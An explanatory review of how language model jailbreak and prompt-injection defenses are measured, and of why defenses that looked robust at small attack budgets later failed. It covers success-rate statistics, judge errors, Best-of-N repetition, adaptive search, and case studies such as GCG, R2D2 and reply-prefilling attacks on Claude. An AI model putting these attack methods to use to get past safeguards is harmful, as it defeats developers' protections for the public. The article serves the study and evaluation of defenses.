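# Language model defenses that looked robust at small attack budgets and later failed

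## What is measured when a language model defense is called robust?

Developers add defenses to large language models to stop them from helping with things like making weapons or breaking into other people's computers, and researchers attack those defenses to see how well they work. People call a defense robust when it keeps working while someone is trying to beat it. The evidence is usually a single number, the attack success rate (ASR). Many defenses that started out with an ASR near zero later failed against attackers who tried for longer or had studied the defense first. Both results can be true, because the ASR depends on what the testers counted and how hard they tried.

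### Attacks and defenses

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Suppose a cinema tells its chatbot never to reveal how a film ends, but the chatbot does so when a customer asks for the ending as a bedtime story. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most or all of the forbidden requests in a domain, as the bedtime story would if it worked for nearly every film the cinema shows. Each study sets its own threshold for "most", so two universal jailbreaks can work on very different shares of the forbidden requests.

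A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material a model reads, which divert it from its user's task. For example, a shopper asks an assistant to summarize reviews of a toaster, but invisible text on one of the pages tells AI readers to praise a certain kettle, and the assistant praises the kettle in its summary. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish prompt injection, which defies the user's wishes, from jailbreaking, which defies those of the model's designer.

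The most basic defense is refusal training, in which developers train a model to decline harmful requests. Adversarial training adds known attacks to the training examples. Developers can also put safety instructions in the system prompt, the text a model reads before the conversation begins. Representation-based defenses change the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, or monitor them for signs of trouble. Filters screen or scramble incoming text before it reaches the model. Safeguard classifiers are separate models, or small probes attached to the main one, that block harmful inputs or outputs. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that existing defenses of these kinds are ad hoc and that nobody can analyze their security formally, so their robustness has to be measured by testing.

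Deployed products combine several defenses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two forms of one model with identical weights. Fable has additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. Anthropic also found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests on its chat site. An attack success rate for "Claude" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which configuration was tested.

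### What the rate counts

ASR is the share of attack goals, or of attempts, that succeed, and the choice between goals and attempts can change the figure a great deal. Go back to the cinema. A tester picks 100 films and ten ways of asking, and sends every combination, which makes 1,000 attempts. Fifty of them draw out an ending. The ASR per attempt is 5%, but that is compatible with very different defenses:

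| Where the 50 successes fall | ASR per attempt | Films that give way at least once in ten attempts | Films that the best single phrasing opens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 films, each to all ten phrasings | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 50 films, each to one phrasing, with the successes spread evenly over the phrasings | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 50 films, all to the same phrasing | 5% | 50% | 50% |

The third column is ASR at k, the share of goals reached at least once within k attempts, where k is ten. The last column is the relevant one for a universal jailbreak. A prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan provides a real example of ASR at k. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

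Published comparisons sometimes mix these counts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize one such comparison, between two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. The older attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request. GCG scored 31% and the newer attack scored 89%. But the GCG figure came from one answer per request, while the newer attack drew 392, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and kept the most promising one. A request with a 1% chance of getting through on each try has a 98% chance of getting through at least once in 392 tries, so the two figures don't show which attack is better.

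The same researchers also sent each of 160 requests from an earlier study, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a setting that makes the answers more random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The earlier study had reported 31% for a single try and 88% for its best jailbreak. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but repetition alone seems to have worked nearly as often as the best jailbreak.

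Some researchers report more than one measure. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) defines a jailbreak's "strength" as its average score over repeated answers and its "success" as its highest score.

The ASR also depends on which requests are tested. Those 160 supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten under "political activities", Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Answering such requests raises a model's ASR even though there is nothing wrong with answering them.

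### Who decides that an attack succeeded

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier outputs the wrong label. With a chatbot, somebody has to read the answer and decide whether it is harmful. Rando and colleagues note that even people struggle with this if they aren't experts, for instance when judging whether dangerous instructions would be useful. Large tests also produce far more answers than people can read. Researchers therefore usually use another language model, called the judge, to evaluate the answers.

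The judge's mistakes go straight into the result. Write α for the true share of successes, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one answer per goal, the ASR that a test will report on average is

$$\text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed exactly half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured attack success rates (ASRs) are 60% and 46%, because the judge has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% on the first system, but rates of 76% and 16% on the second. For a perfect defense, the true ASR (α) is zero, and the measured ASR is the judge's false-positive rate.

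Judge errors are a bigger problem at larger attack budgets. If a tester sends thousands of attempts per goal and stops at the first one the judge flags, even a judge that is only occasionally wrong will eventually count a harmless answer as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checks how often this happens, using 6,642 hand-labeled answers from four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One of the attacks was Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of the same request. In one comparison, Best-of-N looked like the strongest attack but dropped to weakest once the researchers multiplied each attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that were harmful.

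The paper's main finding is that judges do on average only slightly better than a coin flip. But people labeled only answers that an automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right, and the figure describes only the hard cases. Those cases still determine an ASR, and judge error could explain some of the rise in ASR with budget in the literature. It is therefore worth checking whether anyone read the answers counted as successful attacks. Nasr and colleagues verified all of their attacks by hand.

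Judges can also err in a defense's favor. Rando and colleagues describe the extreme case, a defense that guarantees itself a perfect score by running the test's own judge internally and rejecting whatever that judge labels unsafe.

### Budgets and access

The attack budget is whatever an attacker or tester may spend, and studies count it in units that don't convert neatly.

- A query is one input sent to the model.
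- An optimization step is one round in which an automated attack revises its candidates, and a step can contain many queries. Nasr and colleagues give GCG's usual budget as 500 steps of 512 queries each, which comes to 256,000 queries for a single string of 20 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word).
- A turn is one message from the user with the model's reply. A ten-turn conversation may appear in a paper as one attempt or as ten queries.
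- Hours can mean hours of human work or hours of computer time. Human hours matter a lot here, because manual attacks on language models still outperformed automated ones when Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025.
- Money buys all of the above, which makes it the nearest thing to a common unit, though prices move.

How much a query helps an attacker depends on what the attacker gets back. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With full access to the model ("white-box"), an attacker has the weights and internal states and can compute gradients, which show how to change an input to push the output in a chosen direction. A thousand queries with gradients are therefore a much bigger budget than a thousand without. With access to outputs and their probabilities, the attacker learns the probability the model assigned to each possible next token, and so can tell which failed attempts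 came close. With access to outputs only, the attacker sees just the text, roughly as a chatbot user does.

An attack's budget is also separate from whether the attack is adaptive. A static attack uses a fixed prompt or set of prompts whatever the defense does. Someone designs an adaptive attack for a particular defense or revises it in response to the defense's behavior. Sending Llama 2 the same request 50 times increases the budget without any adaptation. Most of the well-known breaks changed both at once. The original test replayed old prompts, and the later one used a method built for the defense and many more queries. Such a result proves that the defense can be broken, but we can't tell from it how much of the failure came from the larger budget and how much from the adaptation.

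### The record with image classifiers

The clearest cases of attackers adapting to defenses come from older research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people notice nothing odd, but a classifier mislabels it. Many defenses against such images appeared in the 2010s, and attackers kept breaking them.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and evaded all ten. One detector caught 98.5% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attack ignored it. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack algorithm against the defended network instead of the undefended one, and it succeeded every time with only about 10% more distortion. Six of the ten methods were much weaker than believed even against an attack that ignored them. The researchers considered only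 one method, which used randomness, "not completely broken".

A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients. The usual attacks follow the gradient to find a harmful change to the image. These defenses made the gradient useless without removing the harmful changes, so the attacks failed and the defenses looked strong. The team found ways around this and broke six of the seven defenses completely and the other partially. The developers of one randomized defense had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran an attack over the whole range of random settings and cut the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

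The claims made for two of the nine defenses held up, and both defenses used forms of adversarial training. Those claims were also more modest than the others. Under attack, the two defenses still labeled about 47% and 15% of images correctly, though under different test conditions.

By 2020 more developers knew to test their defenses against adaptive attacks, but this didn't help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the recent defenses they examined, even though the developers had attempted adaptive evaluations. They chose these defenses for teaching purposes, so the result doesn't estimate how many defenses fail in general, but it does show that a developer's own adaptive attack can be too weak. The situation has not changed much since. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*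 (2026), adversarial training still holds up but reduces ordinary accuracy and scales poorly to large models, while defenses with mathematical guarantees typically cover only changes smaller than the eye can detect.

In the image literature, "robust" had a fairly strict meaning. A developer set a limit on how far the image could change and claimed that no attack within that limit would work, however long it ran. Athalye and colleagues argued that capping an attacker's computing power, for instance at fewer than several thousand iterations, is not meaningful, and that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not increase robustness.

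Image researchers agree on a limit to how far an attacker may change the input, but language models have no such limit, since nearly any text might be an attack. Nasr and colleagues want to keep the rest of the image researchers' convention and leave the attacker's computing power uncapped. They complain that most developers of language model defenses replay fixed sets of old prompts or run generic attacks on small budgets, instead of fitting attacks to the defense and giving them large budgets, as image researchers learned to do. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. With methods fitted to each defense, they raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve.

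## Why does a low success rate in a short test say little about a longer attack?

An attacker can turn a very low success rate into a very high one just by trying repeatedly, without adapting to the defense.

### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose each attempt at a forbidden request succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the attempts before it. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, which is the ASR at k, is therefore

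$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.1% of succeeding, the defense looks excellent in a test with one attempt per request. But the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and nearly 100% after 10,000, even though the defense has not changed. When p is small, this chance depends almost entirely on p times the number of attempts, k. A developer who cuts p to a tenth therefore offsets only a tenfold increase in the number of attempts.

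*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that judge errors accumulate by the same formula. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, a test with 1,000 attempts per request would report an ASR of about 63% even against a perfect defense.

The formula holds only if the attempts are independent and p stays the same. A model set to always give its most likely answer will usually repeat that answer when the prompt is fixed, so 10,000 attempts with that prompt are usually equivalent to one. To check for this, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct answers to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. A ratio near 1 means that nearly all the attempts produced different answers.

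### What a test without successes proves

Testers have to infer p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from results. If n attempts all fail, they usually rule out any p that would have given n straight failures less than a 5% chance. The largest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

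*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to common safety benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. For 2,100 prompts, the largest set the paper reviews, the bound is 0.14%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers on the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark 73% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

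Suppose p equals the bound. By the bound's definition, another n attempts would all fail with probability 5%, so at least one would succeed with probability 95%. A defense that stops all 1,000 attempts in a test could therefore still have a 95% chance of failing against another 1,000.

That is the worst case consistent with the data, and the true p may be far lower. A tester who started out treating every value of p as equally likely should, after n failures, put the chance of at least one success in the next n attempts at about one half. For an attacker who makes 10n attempts, the chance is about 91%. A tester with good reason to expect a strong defense would start from a different assumption and get lower figures. But n failures alone can't justify much confidence that the next 10n attempts will all fail.

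### Requests of unequal difficulty

So far we have assumed that p is the same for every request. In practice, p varies a lot between requests, and this changes the curve. We can compare three versions of the cinema chatbot that must not reveal how films end. In each version, a single attempt on a randomly chosen film succeeds 0.1% of the time. In the "equal" version, every film has p = 0.1%. In the "concentrated" version, one film in a hundred has p = 10% and the rest have p = 0. In the "spread" version, p varies smoothly across films and is very close to zero for many of them and much higher than average for a few.

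| Attempts per film | ASR at k, equal | ASR at k, spread | ASR at k, concentrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 8.3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 36% | 1% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 65% | 1% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 83% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per film can't distinguish these chatbots, however many films it covers. Testers have to make repeated attempts on the same films to see the difference.

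The spread column comes from a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1},$$

and the table uses a = 0.3 and b = 299.7, which keeps the average at 0.1%. To find the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts, average (1 − p)^k over this density. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k just replaces b with b + k, so the integral has an exact answer in terms of the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions:

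$$\frac{\Gamma(a+b)\,\Gamma(b+k)}{\Gamma(b)\,\Gamma(a+b+k)}\;\approx\;\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,k^{-a}\quad\text{for large }k.$$

So the unbroken share falls as a power of k. After k attempts, the requests that remain are mostly those with p below about 1/k, because an attacker has probably broken the others. Near zero, the density of p behaves like p^(a−1), so the share of requests with p below 1/k is proportional to (1/k)^a. With a = 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unbroken share roughly in half. A smaller a means more requests with p near zero and a slower fall.

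Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that any distribution that behaves like p^(a−1) near zero, not just the Beta distribution, produces the power law, and that under mild conditions no other kind does. The hardest requests therefore determine how an attack goes at large budgets, and a short test gives the least information about those requests.

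A model that answers a harmful request safely once may still answer it harmfully when sampled many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five small open-weight models the 313 StrongREJECT requests without any jailbreak. When each model gave its single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully and Phi-4 answered 1.0% harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Phi-4 to 27.1%. An automated judge scored the answers and may have marked some harmless ones as harmful, so the true shares may be lower.

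### Best-of-N Jailbreaking

The best-known experiment on repetition with commercial models is in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). It used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and sent each model up to 10,000 copies of every request with small random changes to the text. The changes didn't depend on how the model had responded to earlier copies. An automated judge flagged possible successes, and people reviewed them.

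Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when each was asked once in plain words, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave none. With 10,000 altered copies of each request, the attack success rate (ASR) was 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 89% on GPT-4o. With only 100 copies per request, the ASR was already 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, where the attack cost $9.

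With 500 attempts per request, altered text succeeded at least 3.5 times as often as plain repetition on each of the three models the paper compares. Luck also mattered. When the researchers sent a successful altered prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time.

All these models are now out of date. The shape of the curve has lasted longer as a research topic. Hughes and colleagues found that for most models the ASR after N attempts roughly followed

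$$-\ln(\text{ASR}) = c\,N^{-a},$$

where c and a differ by model. When the ASR is close to 1, −ln(ASR) is close to 1 − ASR, the unbroken share, so this is the power law derived above. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the ASR at 10,000. For text attacks the average error was 4.4 percentage points, and the forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended with a high ASR.

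Llama 3 8B didn't fit the pattern, because its ASR rose faster than any power law. When Schaeffer and colleagues looked at the individual requests, they found that the attack had succeeded on every one within the budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise. For this model and the others, the chance that every attempt on a given request would fail decreased exponentially with the number of attempts, as 1 − (1 − p)^k implies.

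### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer can't reliably forecast the ASR at a budget too large to test by estimating p for each request from n attempts and putting the estimates into the formula. If all n attempts at a request fail, its estimated p is zero, so the formula predicts that no number of attempts will succeed. By the rule of three, however, those n failures show only that p is probably below 3/n.

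Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by fitting one Beta distribution to the success counts of all requests together. A request with no successes then counts as hard, but not as impossible. Once they have an estimate of a, they start from the measured ASR at n and extend it to a larger budget N:

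$$\text{ASR at }N\;\approx\;1-(1-\text{ASR at }n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}.$$

If 40% of requests are still unbroken after 100 attempts and a is 0.3, about 20% should be unbroken after 1,000. The team tested the method on twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one case, random text alterations broke 92.6% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini, where the Beta method predicted 89.4% and the obvious method 77.2%.

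The same data show that the ranking of attacks can change as the budget grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random alteration did worse than a model trained to write jailbreaks on the first attempt, but was ahead by the fifteenth. Someone who tested only one attempt per request would have picked the wrong attack as the greater threat.

Extending a straight line on a logarithmic plot, as Hughes and colleagues did, avoids modelling the distribution but is unreliable when data are scarce. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The points on the plot all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and the power law may not hold yet at small budgets. Some of these lines predicted success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues also fit a Beta distribution, and they spend most of their samples on the hardest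 requests because the easy ones carry little information about large budgets.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes even the power law, arguing that the exponent keeps growing with the number of attempts. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve, which leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does. Biroli fitted the model to 100 alterations per request on two small Qwen models, then forecast the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 alterations. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta method. However, the fit used 300 answers to each alteration, or 30,000 per request, which is more than the attack it was predicting. The main judge was also poor, since people agreed with only 14% of its flags on the smaller model, although the forecasts held up about as well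 under a stricter judge.

If Biroli is right, forecasts based on a fixed power law will tend to underestimate attack success at large budgets, which would fit the underestimates in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Biroli also offers an explanation for a report by Halder and colleagues that success speeds up from a power law to an exponential once the budget is large enough. A benchmark has a limited number of requests, and when only the hardest one is left, the curve follows that request. Much the same thing happened with Llama 3 8B.

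All of these methods need some successful attacks to work with. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast failures that never occurred in testing. They measured the budget as the number of different queries, as in a deployment with many users, and tried to predict how dangerous the worst query would be. For each query, they computed the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful output. That probability is above zero even if the model refuses in every sampled response, so a test without failures still yields useful data.

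The team converted each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, suggests that the highest score among n queries should rise roughly in a straight line with ln n. The team therefore drew a line through the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it. They tested this method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of the forecasts of the worst query's risk were that close, and 34% were too low. A factor of ten is a loose standard, because a forecast of 1% meets it if the true risk is anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, but such a forecast is still much better than treating zero failures as zero risk.

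A particular output is only a stand-in for harmful answers in general, which can take countless forms. Angell and colleagues estimate the overall probability of a harmful answer using importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, sample from it, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original was 5,000 times less likely to give each of those. The original's rate is then one in 10,000. The method can estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

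Every such forecast applies only to inputs like those in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues can be badly wrong if deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacked. An attacker looks for such inputs on purpose, whereas ordinary users may send them by chance.

### Attackers who learn

Jones and colleagues assume attackers who don't adapt and say so, and Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude adaptive jailbreaks from their method. When an attacker learns, p is different on every attempt. Write p₁ for the chance of success on the first attempt, given what the attacker knows then, p₂ for the chance on the second if the first has failed, and so on. The chance of at least one success in k attempts becomes

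$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_k).$$

This curve can stay flat for a long time and then jump. If an approach works once in 100,000 tries, there is a 95% chance that 5,000 attempts all fail. If the attacker then finds a different approach that works 1% of the time, 300 more attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. The rule of three, applied to the 5,000 failures, would have put the success rate per attempt below 0.06%, and at that rate 300 more attempts would have only a 16% chance of at least one success. That bound was correct only for the old approach. Some long prompt-injection campaigns have succeeded only late.

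Rewording a request can greatly change p. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each request 25 times, without trying to produce jailbreaks. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the most effective rewording. One attempt with that rewording was about as likely to succeed as 200,000 attempts with the original. Even a precise estimate of p for the original wording couldn't have predicted this increase.

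Attackers can also use earlier results to find a better approach, rather than relying on chance. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), attacks succeeded about 13 percentage points more often when their closest predecessor had worked than when it had failed. Retraining the defending model between rounds did not clearly change this advantage. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) gave automated attackers only the ten weakest jailbreaks from a larger collection. Attackers that chose among them at random had an attack success rate of about 20%, averaged over 15 models, while those that learned from feedback which jailbreak to use reached about 50%.

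Larger gaps are harder to interpret. In *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026), a search guided by feedback succeeded on 90% of 50 harmful requests to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss:120B, while fixed jailbreaks written by people succeeded on 8%. The two kinds of attack also differed in form, so the search may not explain the whole gap.

Feedback doesn't always help an attacker, at least over short runs. In early tests for *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attacking model had ten turns and was told after each one whether it had got past the monitor and whether it had jailbroken Gemini. It did no better than ten independent tries at the first turn. The team then used an automated optimizer to improve the attacker's instructions, and success on a single turn rose from 20% to 26%.

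*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) also found that extra effort brought diminishing returns. One of its attacks, TAP, repeatedly revises its prompts in response to the model's answers. Of TAP's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5, 247 came at the first step, and new successes were much rarer by the third. This is some evidence against the idea that persistence always helps. But the same pattern would appear if some requests were easier than others and succeeded first, even if the attack could keep learning. A search that lasts a few steps also can't show whether an attacker would find something new after several thousand.

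## What happened to refusal training when attackers had more attempts and more turns?

In 2023 and early 2024, refusal training seemed to work well on some models. Researchers then broke those models by tailoring attacks to each one, searching longer for attacks that worked, or both. Today's models resist the old fixed jailbreaks far better, but attackers who keep trying and adapt their approach still get through.

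### Why Llama 2 Chat and R2D2 looked robust

Meta's Llama 2 Chat was one of the models that held up against early attacks. Two standard attacks of the time, PAIR and TAP, used a second language model as the attacker. PAIR rewrites a request after each refusal and aims to succeed within about twenty queries. TAP tries several lines of rewrites at once and drops the unpromising ones. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) collected the early results for Llama 2 7B Chat, in which PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests and TAP on 4%.

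GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply, had a far larger budget, usually 256,000 queries per string. Against this one model, it succeeded on 54% of requests in one test, 32% in another and 3% in a third. The three tests used different requests and judges, so even the baseline was uncertain.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, trained a model called R2D2 specifically to withstand GCG. They kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and used GCG to keep improving those prompts against the current version of the model. For a prompt x, GCG looks for a string that makes the model likely to open its reply with some compliant text t. Training therefore penalized the model by

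$$-\log\bigl(1-P(t\mid x)\bigr)\;-\;\log P(r\mid x),$$

where r is a fixed refusal. The penalty is small when the model is unlikely to start with t and likely to refuse. A third term kept the model useful for ordinary conversation.

GCG then succeeded on only 5.9% of requests to R2D2, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. But every prompt in the pool was a harmful request followed by a string. PAIR and TAP, which reword the request itself, succeeded on 48% and 61% of requests to R2D2 in the same benchmark. Mazeika and colleagues noted that R2D2's robustness improved less against attacks unlike GCG and suggested training on several kinds of attack.

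### Fitting the attack to the model

Andriushchenko and colleagues first released their attacks in 2024. They started by inserting each of 50 harmful requests into one standard prompt. If that failed on a model, they adapted the attack to that model by rewriting the prompt, moving parts of it, or exploiting a feature of the provider's interface. They didn't rewrite the prompt for individual requests.

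The attack also used a random search on models that reveal the probabilities of their next words. The search altered a string at the end of the prompt and kept any change that made a compliant opening to the response more likely. It could run for 10,000 iterations, with about one query each, and restart up to ten times, allowing roughly 100,000 queries per request.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the attacks succeeded on all 50 requests for nearly every model, including Llama 2 Chat, R2D2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception at 96%. The intermediate results help to separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of search:

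| Model | Standard prompt | Standard prompt with search | Changed prompt, no search | Best combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 0% or not reported | 100% |
| R2D2 | 8% | 12% | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | not much higher | 72% | 100% |

Attacks on R2D2 and GPT-4o succeeded mainly because attackers adapted them to the model. Thousands of search steps on the standard prompt barely affected R2D2, but a differently structured prompt jailbroke it on 90% of requests without any search. The researchers chose that structure because R2D2 had learned to refuse requests followed by a string. The same prompt alone failed on Llama 2 7B Chat. A tester who used only one of the two prompts could have ranked either model as more robust, depending on the prompt.

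Search mattered more for the Llama models. It was enough on its own for Llama 3. For Llama 2 7B Chat, it succeeded on 50% of requests, and the rest came from starting the search with strings that had worked on easier requests. Reusing strings also made the search faster, and most requests to Llama 3 then took fewer than 200 iterations. Running 4,000 iterations took about 21 minutes on one graphics processor. GCG had usually used far more queries than that, so a small query budget can't explain its earlier failures. These counts leave out the hours that the researchers spent designing prompts.

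Anthropic's interface didn't reveal probabilities, so this kind of search was impossible on Claude. It did let users write the start of Claude's reply, so the researchers combined that feature with their prompt. Claude 2.1 took the most attempts. The attack success rate was 14% with one try per request, 64% with ten and 100% with a hundred, although about 20% of the attacks that the judge counted as successes on this model had failed. The newer Claude 3 Opus complied with 76% of requests on the first try and all of them within ten. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, newer still, complied with all of them on the first try.

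### More attempts against recent models

Those models are all out of date, and later tests put current ones under similar pressure. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack other models working as agents on tasks such as reviewing expense claims or drafting replies to customers. An attack succeeded if, for example, the agent leaked a secret or approved something it shouldn't have. Most of the 21 scenarios involve prompt injection or disclosure, so they test more than the refusal of harmful requests. Each contest lasted up to 15 rounds. The attacker had memory of earlier rounds, while the defender started a new session each time.

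In the first round, attackers won none of the contests against Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 and 1% of those against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within 15 rounds, they won 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively, and the rates were still rising when the contests ended. Jain and colleagues give slightly higher figures in their conference abstract, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

This increase doesn't prove that the attackers learned anything. If each round has a 1% chance of success, 15 independent rounds have about a 14% chance of at least one success. Claude and GPT-5.4 had no first-round failures, but each faced only 315 first rounds, so their true failure rate could still be nearly 1% per round. The researchers had also revised their scenarios to let successes emerge over several rounds, which makes a low initial success rate and a later rise more likely.

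A smaller experiment does isolate the effect of learning from earlier attempts. Jain and colleagues gave two groups of attackers 15 attempts each on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests, and those who couldn't won none of 36. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but the difference is still large without them, at 11 wins to none.

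Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also reported results for their feedback-guided search with budgets of 10 to 100 attempts per request. Each attempt was a single query containing an invented conversation that led up to the harmful request. The table gives the share of 50 requests that drew a nearly complete harmful answer at least once and, in parentheses, the share that drew a fully detailed one.

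| Model | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| qwen3-8B | 100% (62%) | 100% (88%) | 100% (94%) |
| llama3.1:70B | 96% (36%) | 100% (68%) | 100% (90%) |
| gpt-oss:20B | 76% (48%) | 96% (78%) | 100% (90%) |
| gpt-oss:120B | 40% (28%) | 74% (46%) | 90% (72%) |

To reach 90% on gpt-oss:120B, the attack needed more than five times the budget that was enough for qwen3-8B and llama3.1:70B. The two gpt-oss models are the newest of the four, so the newer models were harder to break in this test. But a test limited to ten attempts would have made gpt-oss:120B look much safer than it was.

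In tests by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, the rate of fully detailed answers from gpt-oss:120B rose by 18 percentage points between 10 and 50 attempts and by another 26 between 50 and 100. Their conclusion that attempts beyond the fiftieth add little therefore doesn't hold for these answers. The scoring is a weak point because gpt-oss:120B judged all the answers, including its own, and the researchers left human checks for future work.

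### More turns in one conversation

Extra turns differ from extra attempts because the model's input includes the earlier conversation. An attacker can lead up to a request gradually, but the model also has more chances to detect what the user is after. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers won 57% of contests against defenders that started afresh each round and 31% against defenders that kept the conversation history. Attackers given instructions suited to a continuing conversation did worse, winning 15%.

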